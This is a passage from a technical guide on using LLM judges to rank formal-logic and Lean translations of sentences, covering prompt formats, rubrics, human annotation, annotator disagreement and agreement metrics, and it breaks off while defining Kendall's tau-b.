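A solver can also find evidence about a single statement, without a reference or other candidates. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for people who review Lean statements. The tool searches for counterexamples, checks whether a statement's assumptions contradict each other, and tests whether each assumption is needed. For example, a theorem that assumes both n < 3 and n > 5 is true whatever it concludes, so it almost certainly isn't what the writer meant.

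The researchers ran these checks on 1,527 statements with labels for faithfulness, most of them model translations of textbook exercises. They also asked a model, Qwen3.5-122B, to judge whether each statement was faithful. They then tried two ways of combining the results. One was to add the evidence to the judge's prompt, and the other was to let a counterexample or a contradiction overrule the judge:

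| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.845 |
| Judge with the evidence in its prompt | 0.840 |
| Judge, overruled by a counterexample or contradiction | 0.847 |

These differences are tiny, mainly because the checks found a counterexample or a contradiction in only 47 statements. The judge had already rejected 40 of those. Most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, for instance because a quantifier is in the wrong place, and no test of the statement alone can detect that.

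In five of the seven disagreements, the label agreed with the evidence, so the checks caught five errors that the judge had missed. The other two were versions of a textbook exercise that annotators had labelled faithful, but both are false when n = 0, a case that the benchmark's reference formula excludes. Measured against the labels, overruling the judge therefore improved five verdicts and worsened two, though those two labels may be wrong.

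Putting the evidence in the prompt did not help overall. The drop from 0.845 to 0.840 amounts to about seven verdicts, too few to show that the evidence does harm. Zhang and colleagues also found that extra information made little difference. They had GPT-5.2 regrade 16 translations that most human reviewers had judged faithful but at least one of their two judges had rejected. It accepted the same eight with or without the library definitions that each translation used.

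A proof should not always overrule the judge, because it settles only the question put to the solver. If a solver proves two candidates equivalent under a correct matching of names, there is no good reason to call only one of them faithful, and the proof should overrule a judge that does. A counterexample shows that a statement is false, but a faithful translation of a false sentence is also false. Zhang and colleagues found that nine of their 227 statements were false as written in the textbooks. Rejecting every candidate that has a counterexample could reject correct translations of all nine.

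Unneeded assumptions are even weaker evidence. When ProofPatch also counted them as faults, it flagged 85 statements, ten of them wrongly. Eight of those ten were faithful statements with an unneeded assumption. The tool therefore reports unneeded assumptions to the reviewer as remarks rather than faults.

When a counterexample contradicts the judge, it is probably best to ask a person. In the ProofPatch experiment, this would have meant reading seven statements and would also have exposed the two doubtful labels.

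## Asking the judge: scores, comparisons, full rankings and separate criteria

Once the solver has rejected and merged what it can, the judge ranks the formulas that remain. The prompt can be pointwise, pairwise or listwise, and it can contain one broad question about quality or several narrow ones. Both choices affect the ranking and the cost.

Brunello and colleagues use the sentence "Tom likes every cat that is red" as an example in their benchmark. Suppose that a generator translates it in three ways:

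- A: ∀x(Cat(x) ∧ Red(x) → Like(Tom, x))
- B: ∀x(Cat(x) → Like(Tom, x))
- C: ∀x(Cat(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Like(Tom, x))

A is faithful. B means that Tom likes every cat, and C means that everything is a red cat that Tom likes. A solver can prove that C implies B and that B implies A, but it can't determine which of them matches the English.

### Three ways to get a ranking

The formats differ most in the number of calls they need:

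| Format | Calls for n candidates | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 8 | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | n | 3 | 4 | 8 | Ties |
| Pairwise | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 6 | 28 | Cycles |
| Pairwise, both orders | n(n − 1) | 6 | 12 | 56 | Conflicting verdicts on one pair |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Missing candidates, or ranks confused with order |

A pointwise prompt contains the sentence, the meanings of the symbols, one candidate and a scale. A program then sorts the candidates by score.

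These scores often tie. If the judge can only answer "yes" or "no", at least two of any three candidates must get the same answer. A longer scale may not help much. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade Lean translations from 0 to 10, and accepted those that compiled and scored at least 9. Every accepted translation therefore got either a 10, which their guide reserves for a matching meaning, or a 9, for a tiny mismatch. A Lean expert, who could see the judge's grades, regraded 138 accepted translations. The expert put only three below 9, but disagreed with the judge about whether another 20 deserved a 9 or a 10. The scale works well for accepting translations but can't reliably rank the good ones.

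With a pairwise prompt, the judge receives the sentence and two candidates and decides which candidate is better. *Sage* (2026) uses this format to compare Lean statements from different systems, with five possible answers from "much worse" to "much better". The judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) treats conflicts the same way, but warns that some of these ties hide a real difference in quality.

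Someone then has to turn the verdicts into a ranking. Borda counting gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. Suppose the judge compares the three translations in both orders:

| Pair | Verdict | Verdict with the order swapped | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A gets 1 |
| A and C | A | A | A gets 1 |
| B and C | B | C | B and C get ½ each |

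A wins with 2 points. B and C have half a point each, because the judge picked whichever of them was shown first. If the judge had instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, its verdicts would have formed a cycle, each candidate would have had one point, and the count would not have produced a ranking.

Another method, Bradley–Terry fitting, gives each candidate i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

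P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A candidate with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. A program fits the strengths by choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most likely. If the judge has compared every pair equally often, this gives the same order as counting wins, so Borda counting is enough for three or four candidates. Fitting is more useful when some pairs are missing or have more verdicts than others. It can be a problem with very small sets. Here A won every comparison, so a higher strength for A always fits the verdicts better, and the program needs an extra assumption to reach a finite value.

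*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions tournaments as an alternative to voting. A knockout tournament among n candidates finds a winner in n − 1 comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

A listwise prompt asks for a complete ranking of all the candidates. It is the cheapest format, but the answer is more complicated, so more can go wrong. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) lists the common failures of models at the time: leaving items out, repeating them, refusing the task, and giving a different ranking when the items came in a different order. *Likert or Not* (2025), also about document ranking, reports more malformed answers from listwise prompts than from pointwise ones. Its program tried each failed call up to three times and put any document that was still missing in last place.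 For formulas, it would be safer to discard the incomplete list, because the missing formula may be the only faithful one.

The number lists of Thatikonda and colleagues can be read either as each candidate's rank or as the candidates in order. A prompt can avoid this ambiguity by labeling the candidates with letters and asking for them from best to worst, since a list like "C, A, B" can only be an order.

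### Scores and comparisons on the same pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether direct comparison recovers information that scores lose. The candidates were chatbot answers rather than logic outputs. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each answer came with a reference score, which Landesberg treated as its true quality.

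GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. It scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and it also compared the two directly:

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference on the other pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the judge's improvement over random choice, as a percentage of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve. A judge that chooses at random has a recovery of 0%, and one that always picks the better answer has a recovery of 100%.

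Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-5 could score answers with any whole number up to 100, but it used only about 20 of them. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although the reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it chose one of them 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could often identify the better answer despite having scored both the same.

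Landesberg estimated that, with the judge's underlying noise held fixed, recovery falls from 57.6% on a continuous scale to 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. That is a reason to avoid five-point scales when choosing between similar candidates.

However, the two prompts differed in their instructions as well as their format. The pairwise prompt told GPT-5 to choose one answer unless the two were truly indistinguishable, while the pointwise prompt did not discourage equal scores. The pairs also included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which inflated the recovery figures.

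The gains were less general when the judge had to pick the best of four answers:

| Test | Judge | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,741 prompts, with comparisons missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 prompts, with all six comparisons | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| 40 prompts, with all six comparisons | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Almost none of the prompts in the first test had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. Pairwise judging did worse in both complete tests, though both were small. It also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, because it makes more calls and each call includes two answers. GPT-5's pointwise recovery was nearly four times as high in the third test as in the first, so those two tests must differ in more than the missing comparisons. The three tests don't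 establish which format is better for four candidates.

Landesberg also tried to break ties by scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores, without comparing answers to each other. On 500 prompts, this cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4% because averaging broke many of the ties in favor of the wrong answer. In a simulation, rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

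Ties are probably a problem in logic too, as the 0-to-10 guide for Lean suggests. Forcing a choice may make even more sense in logic than in chat, because once the solver has merged equivalent formulas, two that it has proved different cannot both match the same reading of a sentence. But the prompt should still allow a tie, since the sentence may have two readings or the solver may have run out of time.

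### One grade or nine questions

*Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence from formal mathematics on whether to ask a judge broad or narrow questions. It uses 50 statements from miniF2F, a set of competition-level problems, and 50 from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics. Each statement had three Lean formalizations, one written by people, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Two people independently ranked the three formalizations, with ties allowed.

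Five judge models then scored each formalization against the English statement, without a reference formula. The researchers tried three ways of asking:

1. **One grade.** The judge gave an overall grade from 1 to 5, with any error messages from Lean in its prompt.
2. **Three aspects.** The judge assessed whether the formalization kept the logical structure, whether it represented the mathematical objects correctly, and whether the code was clear and useful.
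3. **Nine questions.** The judge answered separate yes-or-no questions about predicates and their arguments, quantifiers, formulas, relations between propositions, concepts, constants, operators, conciseness and internal consistency. A program averaged the answers within each of the three aspects.

In the second and third setups, Lean itself decided a fourth aspect, validity, by checking whether the code compiled. The final score was

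S = w₁ × logic + w₂ × mathematics + w₃ × quality + w₄ × validity,

where each aspect has a value from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. In this experiment every weight was ¼.

On miniF2F, GPT-4.1-mini ordered 60.0% of pairs in the same way as the first annotator when it gave one grade, and 72.7% when it answered nine questions. With three pairs for each of 50 statements, that is 19 more matches out of 150. Averaging the results for both datasets and both annotators gives the following pairwise matches:

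| Judge | One grade | Three aspects | Nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 44.2% | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.2% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.0% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.8% | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 65.7% | 68.8% |

The annotators matched each other on about 70% of pairs, which is roughly the level the best judges reached. Asking nine questions gave a better result than asking for one grade in 19 of the 20 comparisons behind these averages, and the same result in the other. The choice of questions mattered more than the choice among the three GPT models. GPT-4.1-mini with nine questions did better than GPT-5.4 with one grade.

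The results for complete rankings were less consistent. On ProofNet, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's rankings that exactly matched the second annotator's fell from 36% to 26%.

The first and third setups also differ in how they use Lean. With one grade, the judge could ignore the error messages, whereas in the other setups a quarter of the score always depended on whether the output compiled. Comparing the last two columns of the table isolates the effect of narrower questions, because Lean counts equally in both. Narrower questions add from about 1 point for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 7 for DeepSeek-Math-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-5.4 they add 3 points, less than half of its total improvement.

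Narrow questions may help because each directs the judge to one part of the formula. One miniF2F formalization contained x² + 5 where the problem had x² + 9. A human expert marked the constant as wrong but accepted the logical structure, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected the logical structure because of the constant. A question only about constants makes such confusion less likely. Nine answers also allow many more possible scores than a five-point grade, so some of the gain may come from having fewer ties.

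But a part that looks wrong on its own can be harmless in context. Another problem asks for triangles that are not equilateral, and its formalization excludes triangles with any two sides equal. This exclusion changes nothing, because the formalization also requires a < b < c, which already makes all three sides different. Accepting it was therefore reasonable, but the human expert called it a logical error, and Zhang, Valentino and colleagues count GPT-4.1's acceptance as a mistake.

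The main drawback is that nine separate questions about three candidates take 27 calls instead of 3. Using a smaller model can partly offset this, as GPT-4.1-mini's results show. Putting all nine questions in one prompt would take only 3 calls, but the answers might then influence one another, and the experiment used a separate prompt for each question.

Averaging the answers is also risky when the aim is to find a faithful formula. If four of the questions belong to the logic aspect, one wrong quantifier lowers the final score by only 1/16, while a failure to compile lowers it by ¼. A statement with the wrong meaning could beat a faithful one that has a typing error. Only code that compiles should reach the judge, and any change of meaning should disqualify a candidate.

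### A rule for small sets

The evidence doesn't single out one format for logic, but for about two to four candidates a reasonable procedure is:

1. Score each candidate separately, using narrow questions.
2. If no candidate is faithful, run the generator again.
3. If exactly one is faithful, use it.
4. If several tie for first place, compare only those, in both orders.

If each prompt includes all the questions, three candidates need 3 calls, plus at most 6 more if all of them tie. Scoring comes first because it lets the judge reject the whole set. A listwise prompt is mainly useful when there are too many sentences for the other methods to be practical. In that case, asking a second time with the candidates in a different order is a quick check.

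Whoever chooses the judge should test it with the same format and questions it will use later, because changing these can change how the candidate judges rank. In the averages above, GPT-5.4 ranked below both GPT-4.1 models when each gave one grade, but above them when each assessed three aspects.

### A sample rubric for first-order logic

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful model for a rubric. Its judge first decides whether a Lean statement implies the textbook statement and whether the textbook statement implies the Lean one. A fixed table then converts these answers into a grade. The prompt also warns against common mistakes, such as thinking that an extra assumption strengthens a theorem when it weakens it. Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had rejected faithful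 statements because it misinterpreted a Lean convention.

Meek and colleagues accept a Lean statement that is stronger than the textbook's, because proving it also proves the original. A premise, however, is more dangerous when it is too strong than when it is too weak. Formula B would let a prover conclude that Tom likes a black cat, which the sentence does not support. A premise that is too weak only prevents some correct conclusions.

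The following rubric adapts the two implication questions to first-order logic. The judge receives the sentence, the symbols with their meanings, and one candidate. It answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each question and gives a short reason:

1. **Quantifiers:** Does the formula use "for all" and "there exists" where the sentence requires them, and in the right order?
2. **Connectives:** Are "and", "or", "either … or" and "if … then" correct, and does each arrow point the right way?
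3. **Negation:** Does each "not" apply to the right part?
4. **Arguments:** Does each predicate have the right individuals in the right places?
5. **Conditions:** Does the formula include every condition in the sentence, and no others?
6. **Formula to sentence:** If the formula is true, must the sentence be true?
7. **Sentence to formula:** If the sentence is true, must the formula be true?

The prompt should add that an extra condition before an arrow makes a "for all" formula weaker. A program then uses the last two answers to assign a grade:

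| Formula implies sentence | Sentence implies formula | Grade | Rank as a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | 1 |
| No | Yes | Understates | 2 |
| Yes | No | Overstates | 3 |
| No | No | Different | 4 |

For a theorem to be proved, the middle two grades should swap places. The first five answers help people find the fault, but they don't determine the grade, because a part that looks wrong may be harmless in context. If those five are all "yes" and either of the last two is "no", the judge has probably contradicted itself, and a person should check the formula. A person should also check it if any answer is "?".

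For the sentence about Tom, a judge that answers correctly will grade A as faithful. It will answer "no" to question 5 for B, which leaves out "red", and to question 2 for C, which has ∧ in place of the arrow. B and C both overstate the sentence, so they get the same grade. The solver can break this tie without another call to the judge. C implies B but B does not imply C, so C overstates more, and the final order is A, B, C.

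## Collecting the human rankings

The sentences and formulas in the calibration set should resemble the ones the judge will receive later, and the annotators should answer the same question as the judge.

### Choosing the sentences and candidates

A small random sample of the text that the system will process contains few of the rarer constructions. If "unless" appears in 2% of sentences, a sample of 90 will have about two sentences that use it. It is better to group the sentences by operator and difficulty, then draw some from each group. Thatikonda and colleagues chose their 87 records to cover every combination of operators.

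Difficulty is harder to define. In *Evaluating LLMs Capabilities at Natural Language to Logic Translation*, Brunello, Ferrarese and colleagues (2024) based difficulty on the mistakes 50,608 students made when translating sentences from a logic textbook. They sorted 208 sentences into six levels by the share of first attempts that failed and the average number of attempts before a correct answer. The failure rate ran from 5% at the easiest level to 53% at the hardest. They also tested sentences containing words that often mislead students, such as "at least", "unless", "only if" and "either".

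Models do not always make mistakes on the same sentences as students. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly translated 93% of the sentences at the fourth level but only 81% at the second. It correctly translated 30% of the sentences with "at least", compared with 75% for students. Newer models will have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to also measure difficulty on the generators themselves. One option is to have each generator translate a sentence several times and use a solver to count the non-equivalent formulas.

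If a calibration set deliberately includes extra sentences with rare constructions, the results have to be weighted to match the real text when they are averaged. For example, if rare constructions make up 10% of the real text but half of the calibration set, and a judge agrees with people on 60% of them and 90% of everything else, its unweighted average is 75%, but it would agree with people on 87% of the real text.

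The candidates should come from every generator whose outputs the judge will rank. Some sets should contain no faithful formula, because otherwise the test cannot show whether the judge can reject every candidate in a set. The solver should merge equivalent candidates first, as it will in use, but a few known equivalent pairs are worth keeping to check the annotators.

Annotators also need enough context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a benchmark of Lean statements, includes items that nobody can decide without the surrounding text and definitions. If the judge will see that material, the annotators should too.

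### Writing the instructions

Take two formulas for "All eels are fish", with a list of symbols that defines both E and Eel as "is an eel" and both F and Fish as "is a fish":

- P: ∀x(¬Fish(x) → ¬Eel(x))
- Q: ∀x(E(x) → F(x))

Their order depends entirely on what the instructions ask for:

| What counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalence only | P and Q tie |
| Descriptive predicate names | P is better |
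| Readability, meaning a structure close to the English | Q is better |

If the instructions leave this open, as those for the 87 records did, three careful annotators can give three different answers without any of them making a mistake. For formulas that will go to a theorem prover, the instructions could read:

1. Read the sentence, its context and the list of symbols before you look at the formulas.
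2. Write down every reasonable reading of the sentence. If there is more than one, mark the sentence as ambiguous.
3. For each formula, answer "yes", "no" or "unsure": does it match one of those readings? If you are unsure, give the reason.
4. Rank the formulas by meaning. All faithful formulas tie for first place. Below them, put formulas that understate the sentence, then those that overstate it, then those that do neither.
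5. Ignore naming. Two symbols with the same definition count as the same symbol.
6. Ignore readability in the ranking. If formulas tie, you may note separately which is easiest to read.
7. Leave ties as ties. Do not break them at random.

The third step matters because a ranking alone does not show whether the top formula is any good. The fifth step depends on the definitions being right, so someone should check them first. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) also uses separate criteria for the meaning of the symbols and the meaning of the statement.

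A general quality scale is a poor substitute for these questions. In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang and colleagues used a five-point scale on which 4 meant minor, easily fixed flaws. A human expert used it to rate 25 human-written Lean formalizations from miniF2F that GPT-4.1 had flagged as possibly wrong. The expert found that only 40% captured the logic of the original statement, but the average score across all 25 was 4.04. A missing negation may take seconds to fix, but the prover will draw wrong conclusions from the formula until someone fixes it.

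### Getting independent answers

At least three people should rank each set without seeing one another's answers. With only two, there is no majority when they disagree. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated choosing a judge under different conditions. Going from one human rating per item to three improved the chosen judge more than anything else they varied. They also found that one rating per item was as useful as three if raters could indicate that more than one answer was reasonable. Allowing ties and "unsure" therefore helps get more out of a small budget.

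Annotators must be able to read formulas accurately, which a computer science degree does not guarantee. A short entry test could include a contrapositive and a formula with → after ∃. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a study of judges on mathematics problems, recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and reading. *ReForm* (2025) had active researchers in Lean and related fields check Lean statements for faithfulness, after training them on the guidelines and on borderline cases.

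Having a second annotator review the first one's work helps catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure independent agreement. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, a second annotator reviewed every item, and the final annotations overlapped 81.9% with the first versions. This figure measures how much the review changed the annotations, and two people starting from scratch might have agreed less often.

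The annotators should not know which generator wrote a formula. *ReForm* removed this information, and *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), a study of ordinary translation, hid whether a person or a machine had produced each text. The way a generator names predicates can identify it, which is another reason to rewrite all candidates in a shared vocabulary.

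Each annotator should also see the candidates in a different random order. If everyone sees the same order and tends to favor the first formula, the shared bias will look like agreement.

A candidate judge should not help revise the human labels, because its influence can raise its own agreement with them. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, used GPT-5.2 to flag possible problems for annotators to review, but calculated human agreement from the labels collected before that review.

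### How far people agree

The two annotators in *Beyond Gold Standards*, who could give ties, agreed this often:

| | miniF2F (50 statements) | ProofNet (50 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Same full ranking | 38% | 22% |
| Same order for a pair | 70% | 68.7% |

With ties allowed, three candidates can be ranked in 13 ways. Two people each picking one of these at random would agree on the full ranking about 8% of the time and on the order of a given pair about 35% of the time. The annotators agreed much more often than that, but they still gave different full rankings for most of the statements.

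Zhang and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to agree about complex statements like those in ProofNet. The full rankings fit this conclusion, but the pairwise comparisons hardly do. Annotators disagreed on 45 of the 150 pairs in miniF2F and 47 of the 150 in ProofNet. The ProofNet disagreements were spread over 39 statements, compared with 31 in miniF2F, so more of the full rankings contained a disagreement.

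These figures also limit how well a judge can score. Suppose that each annotator gives the right answer for a pair with probability p, that their mistakes are independent, and that the two possible wrong answers are equally likely. They then agree on a share of pairs equal to

p² + (1 − p)²/2.

For this to be 70%, p must be about 83%. Even a perfect judge would therefore match either annotator on only about 83% of pairs, and a judge that matched them on 70% would be about as accurate as they are. The best judges in the experiment reached roughly that level, so they are comparable to one more annotator but still get many pairs wrong. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than this calculation suggests, and a judge could score well by repeating those mistakes.

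A judge can also agree with a person more often than people agree with each other. When GPT-5.4 answered nine narrow questions, it matched the first annotator on 75.3% of ProofNet pairs, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 68.7%. The rankings alone don't show whether GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the second annotator or shared the first one's preferences.

People seem to agree much more often about whether a formula is correct than about how to rank formulas. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), two experts checked 599 formulas in a logic that describes what agents can bring about over time, and they initially disagreed about only three. The comparison with Lean rankings is rough, because the tasks differ and agreement is easy if most formulas are obviously right or wrong. But it supports asking annotators whether each formula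 is correct as well as asking for a ranking, since much of the disagreement may be about the order of formulas that are equally good or equally bad.

### Errors and ambiguity in FOLIO and MALLS

When annotators rank candidates against a reference formula, their rankings also depend on that formula being correct. In the audit of FOLIO and MALLS by Brunello and colleagues, two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and about whether the sentence was ambiguous in 10.2% and 13%, respectively. They settled all these disagreements by discussion.

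For comparison, they also reviewed 213 entries from GGC, a collection of student translations that instructors had validated with an automatic tool:

| | FOLIO | MALLS | GGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) | 0 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) | 18 (8.4%) |
| Both | 37 (13.5%) | 19 (19%) | 0 |

Of the 275 FOLIO entries, 202 are single-sentence conclusions and 73 are whole stories, so the 42.5% is not a rate per sentence. The researchers' estimate of about 18% per sentence may be too low, because a faulty story can contain more than one wrong sentence.

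Leaving out the ambiguous sentences would not solve the problem. Among the unambiguous entries, 80 of 226 in FOLIO (35%) and 23 of 49 in MALLS (47%) still have a wrong formula.

Correcting the references raised every generator's measured accuracy by at least 11 points:

| Generator | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
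| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Qwen3 led GPT-4o-mini by three points on MALLS before the corrections, but the two tied afterward. Part of the improvement may come from the corrected lists of symbols that the generators also received.

Faulty references can distort the choice of a judge in the same way. If annotators trust a wrong reference, a judge that detects the error will disagree with them and rank below a judge that misses it. Someone should check every reference in the calibration set, or the annotators should rank the candidates from the sentence alone.

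The audit also identified six kinds of ambiguity that kept recurring, and adopted a default reading for each:

| Wording | Possible readings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "Some pets are not mammals" | At least one pet, or at least two | At least one |
| "Either monkeys or birds" | Exactly one of them, or possibly both | Exactly one |
| "Can be categorized as A, B and C" | The categories may overlap, or they may not | May overlap |
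| "X if P" | P is enough for X, or X and P always go together | P is enough |
| "The cube is red" | There is a red cube, or there is only one cube and it is red | There is a red cube |
| "A child has a mother" | Every child, or a particular child | Every child, if the sentence states a general rule |

A list like this helps annotators notice the same ambiguities, when they might otherwise flag very different sentences. When two people labeled the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), a set of language puzzles with no formal logic, one marked 22 items as undecidable and the other marked 106, with only eight in common. The defaults are useful when a dataset can hold only one reference formula, but they do not make the other reading wrong, so annotators should still mark the sentence as ambiguous.

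### What to do when annotators disagree

The audit's example for "either" is "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds". Suppose that there are three candidates:

- Exclusive: ∀x(PetOfPeter(x) → (Monkey(x) ⊕ Bird(x)))
- Inclusive: ∀x(PetOfPeter(x) → (Monkey(x) ∨ Bird(x)))
- Reversed: ∀x((Monkey(x) ∨ Bird(x)) → PetOfPeter(x))

The third is plainly wrong, because it means that Peter owns every monkey and bird. Two annotators rank them in the order shown, while the third annotator puts the inclusive formula first and the exclusive one second. Judge 1 gives the same ranking as the majority, and judge 2 gives the same ranking as the third annotator. Their scores depend on how the researchers treat the disagreement:

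| Treatment | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matches 3 of 3 pairs | Matches 2 of 3 pairs |
| Discussion | 3 of 3, or 2 of 3 if the third annotator persuades the others | The reverse |
| Average rank (1.33, 1.67 and 3) | Squared error of 0.22 | Squared error of 0.89 |
| Keeping every label | Matches 8 of 9 pairs | Matches 7 of 9 pairs |
| Marking the sentence as ambiguous | Matches 2 of 2 pairs | Matches 2 of 2 pairs |

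In the last row, the two reasonable readings count as equally good, so the judges only have to rank both above the reversed formula.

**Majority vote** is simple and removes occasional slips, but it treats the third annotator's legitimate reading as a mistake. Over many such sentences, it favors whichever judge shares the majority's habits. It also produces no winner when three annotators give three different answers, which happened for 13 of 100 Lithuanian items in *Gold vs. Translation* when annotators chose among four categories.

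**Discussion** can correct a mistake that two of the three annotators made, which a vote cannot do, but it can also introduce errors. The experts who disagreed about three temporal formulas settled two of the cases, accepting the formula both times. All six of the study's automated judges had rejected one of these formulas, and four had rejected the other. If those rejections were correct, the discussion made the human labels less accurate, and the judges were penalized for correct answers. Researchers should therefore keep the original labels so that they can check whether the discussion changed which judge agrees best with the annotators.

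**Average rank** preserves some information about how divided the annotators were, but it favors judges that hedge. A judge that tied the first two formulas at 1.5 would have a squared error of 0.06, lower than that of either judge in the table. That may be fair here, since both readings are reasonable, but it is less fair when the annotators disagree because one of them misread an arrow.

**Keeping every label** gives both judges credit in proportion to how many people agree with them. Guerdan and colleagues compared this with majority voting, using toxicity ratings of online comments rather than rankings of logic outputs. They measured how often each judge would agree with people on whether to allow a comment. The raters could choose only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

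When the researchers assumed 30%, choosing the judge by agreement with the majority led them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the same decision as people 55% of the time. Mistral Small would have done so 84% of the time. When they assumed 0%, Claude was the best choice, with 61%, but two of the three measures that used the full spread of labels led to Mistral Small, with 6%. Keeping every label therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice, and much depends on how the researchers compare the labels with the judge's answers.

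Letting annotators give every answer they consider reasonable works better. The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected with single-answer ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with ratings that allowed several answers. For logic, this means accepting any formula that matches one of the readings the annotators wrote down.

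**Marking the sentence as ambiguous** is the fairest treatment when it really has two readings, because this penalizes neither judge for choosing one of them. Researchers should keep the sentence and rank only the faithful formulas as tied. Discarding it would lose the comparison with the reversed formula, and in MALLS would remove half of the data. Annotators should have to write out both readings, or they may mark sentences as ambiguous just to avoid difficult formulas.

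The best way to handle a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause, so researchers should establish the cause first. If someone misread a formula, the annotators can discuss it. If there are two legitimate readings, a tie is suitable. If annotators still disagree about which of two wrong formulas is worse, it is better to keep all their labels than to impose a single order. Comparing the judges under more than one of these treatments is also useful, because if the best judge changes with the treatment, researchers cannot tell from the calibration set which judge is better.

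## Measuring agreement between judge and annotators

After people rank the calibration set, each candidate model ranks it too, and a metric measures how closely the model's ranking matches the human one. The 87-record study used root mean square error, but there are many other metrics, and the choice of metric can change which judge is selected from the same rankings.

### Two judges and six measures

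Suppose that a calibration set has five sentences with three candidates each. The first sentence is "Every bridge is old and narrow", and its candidates are

- A: ∀x(Bridge(x) → (Old(x) ∧ Narrow(x)))
- B: ∀x(Bridge(x) → (Old(x) ∨ Narrow(x)))
- C: ∀x(Old(x) ∧ Narrow(x))

A is faithful to the sentence, B understates it, and C overstates it by making everything old and narrow, so people rank them A, B, C. Sentences 2 to 4 follow the same pattern. Sentence 5, like the sentence about Peter's pets, has two legitimate readings, so A and B are both faithful and tie for first.

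| Sentence | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C | A > B > C | A > C > B |
| 2 | A > B > C | A > B > C | A > C > B |
| 3 | A > B > C | B > A > C | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > B > C | B > A > C | A > C > B |
| 5 | A = B > C | A = B > C | A > B > C |

Exact match is the share of sentences for which the judge gives the same full ranking as the human annotators. Judge X matches them on three of the five sentences and judge Y on one. A ranking with a single swap counts as a mismatch, just as a complete reversal does.

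Pairwise accuracy gives partial credit. Let *c* be the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, and *d* the number they put in opposite orders. Some pairs are ties for people only (*p*), for the judge only (*j*), or for both (*b*). Then

pairwise accuracy = (c + b) / (c + d + p + j + b).

Judge X agrees with the annotators on 13 of the 15 pairs (87%) and judge Y on 11 (73%). Some researchers exclude pairs that the annotators rated as ties. Doing so here gives 86% and 79%, which halves the gap, so a report should state whether it includes ties.

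Kendall's tau-b uses the same counts but runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

τ_b = (c − d) / √((c + d + p)(c + d + j)).

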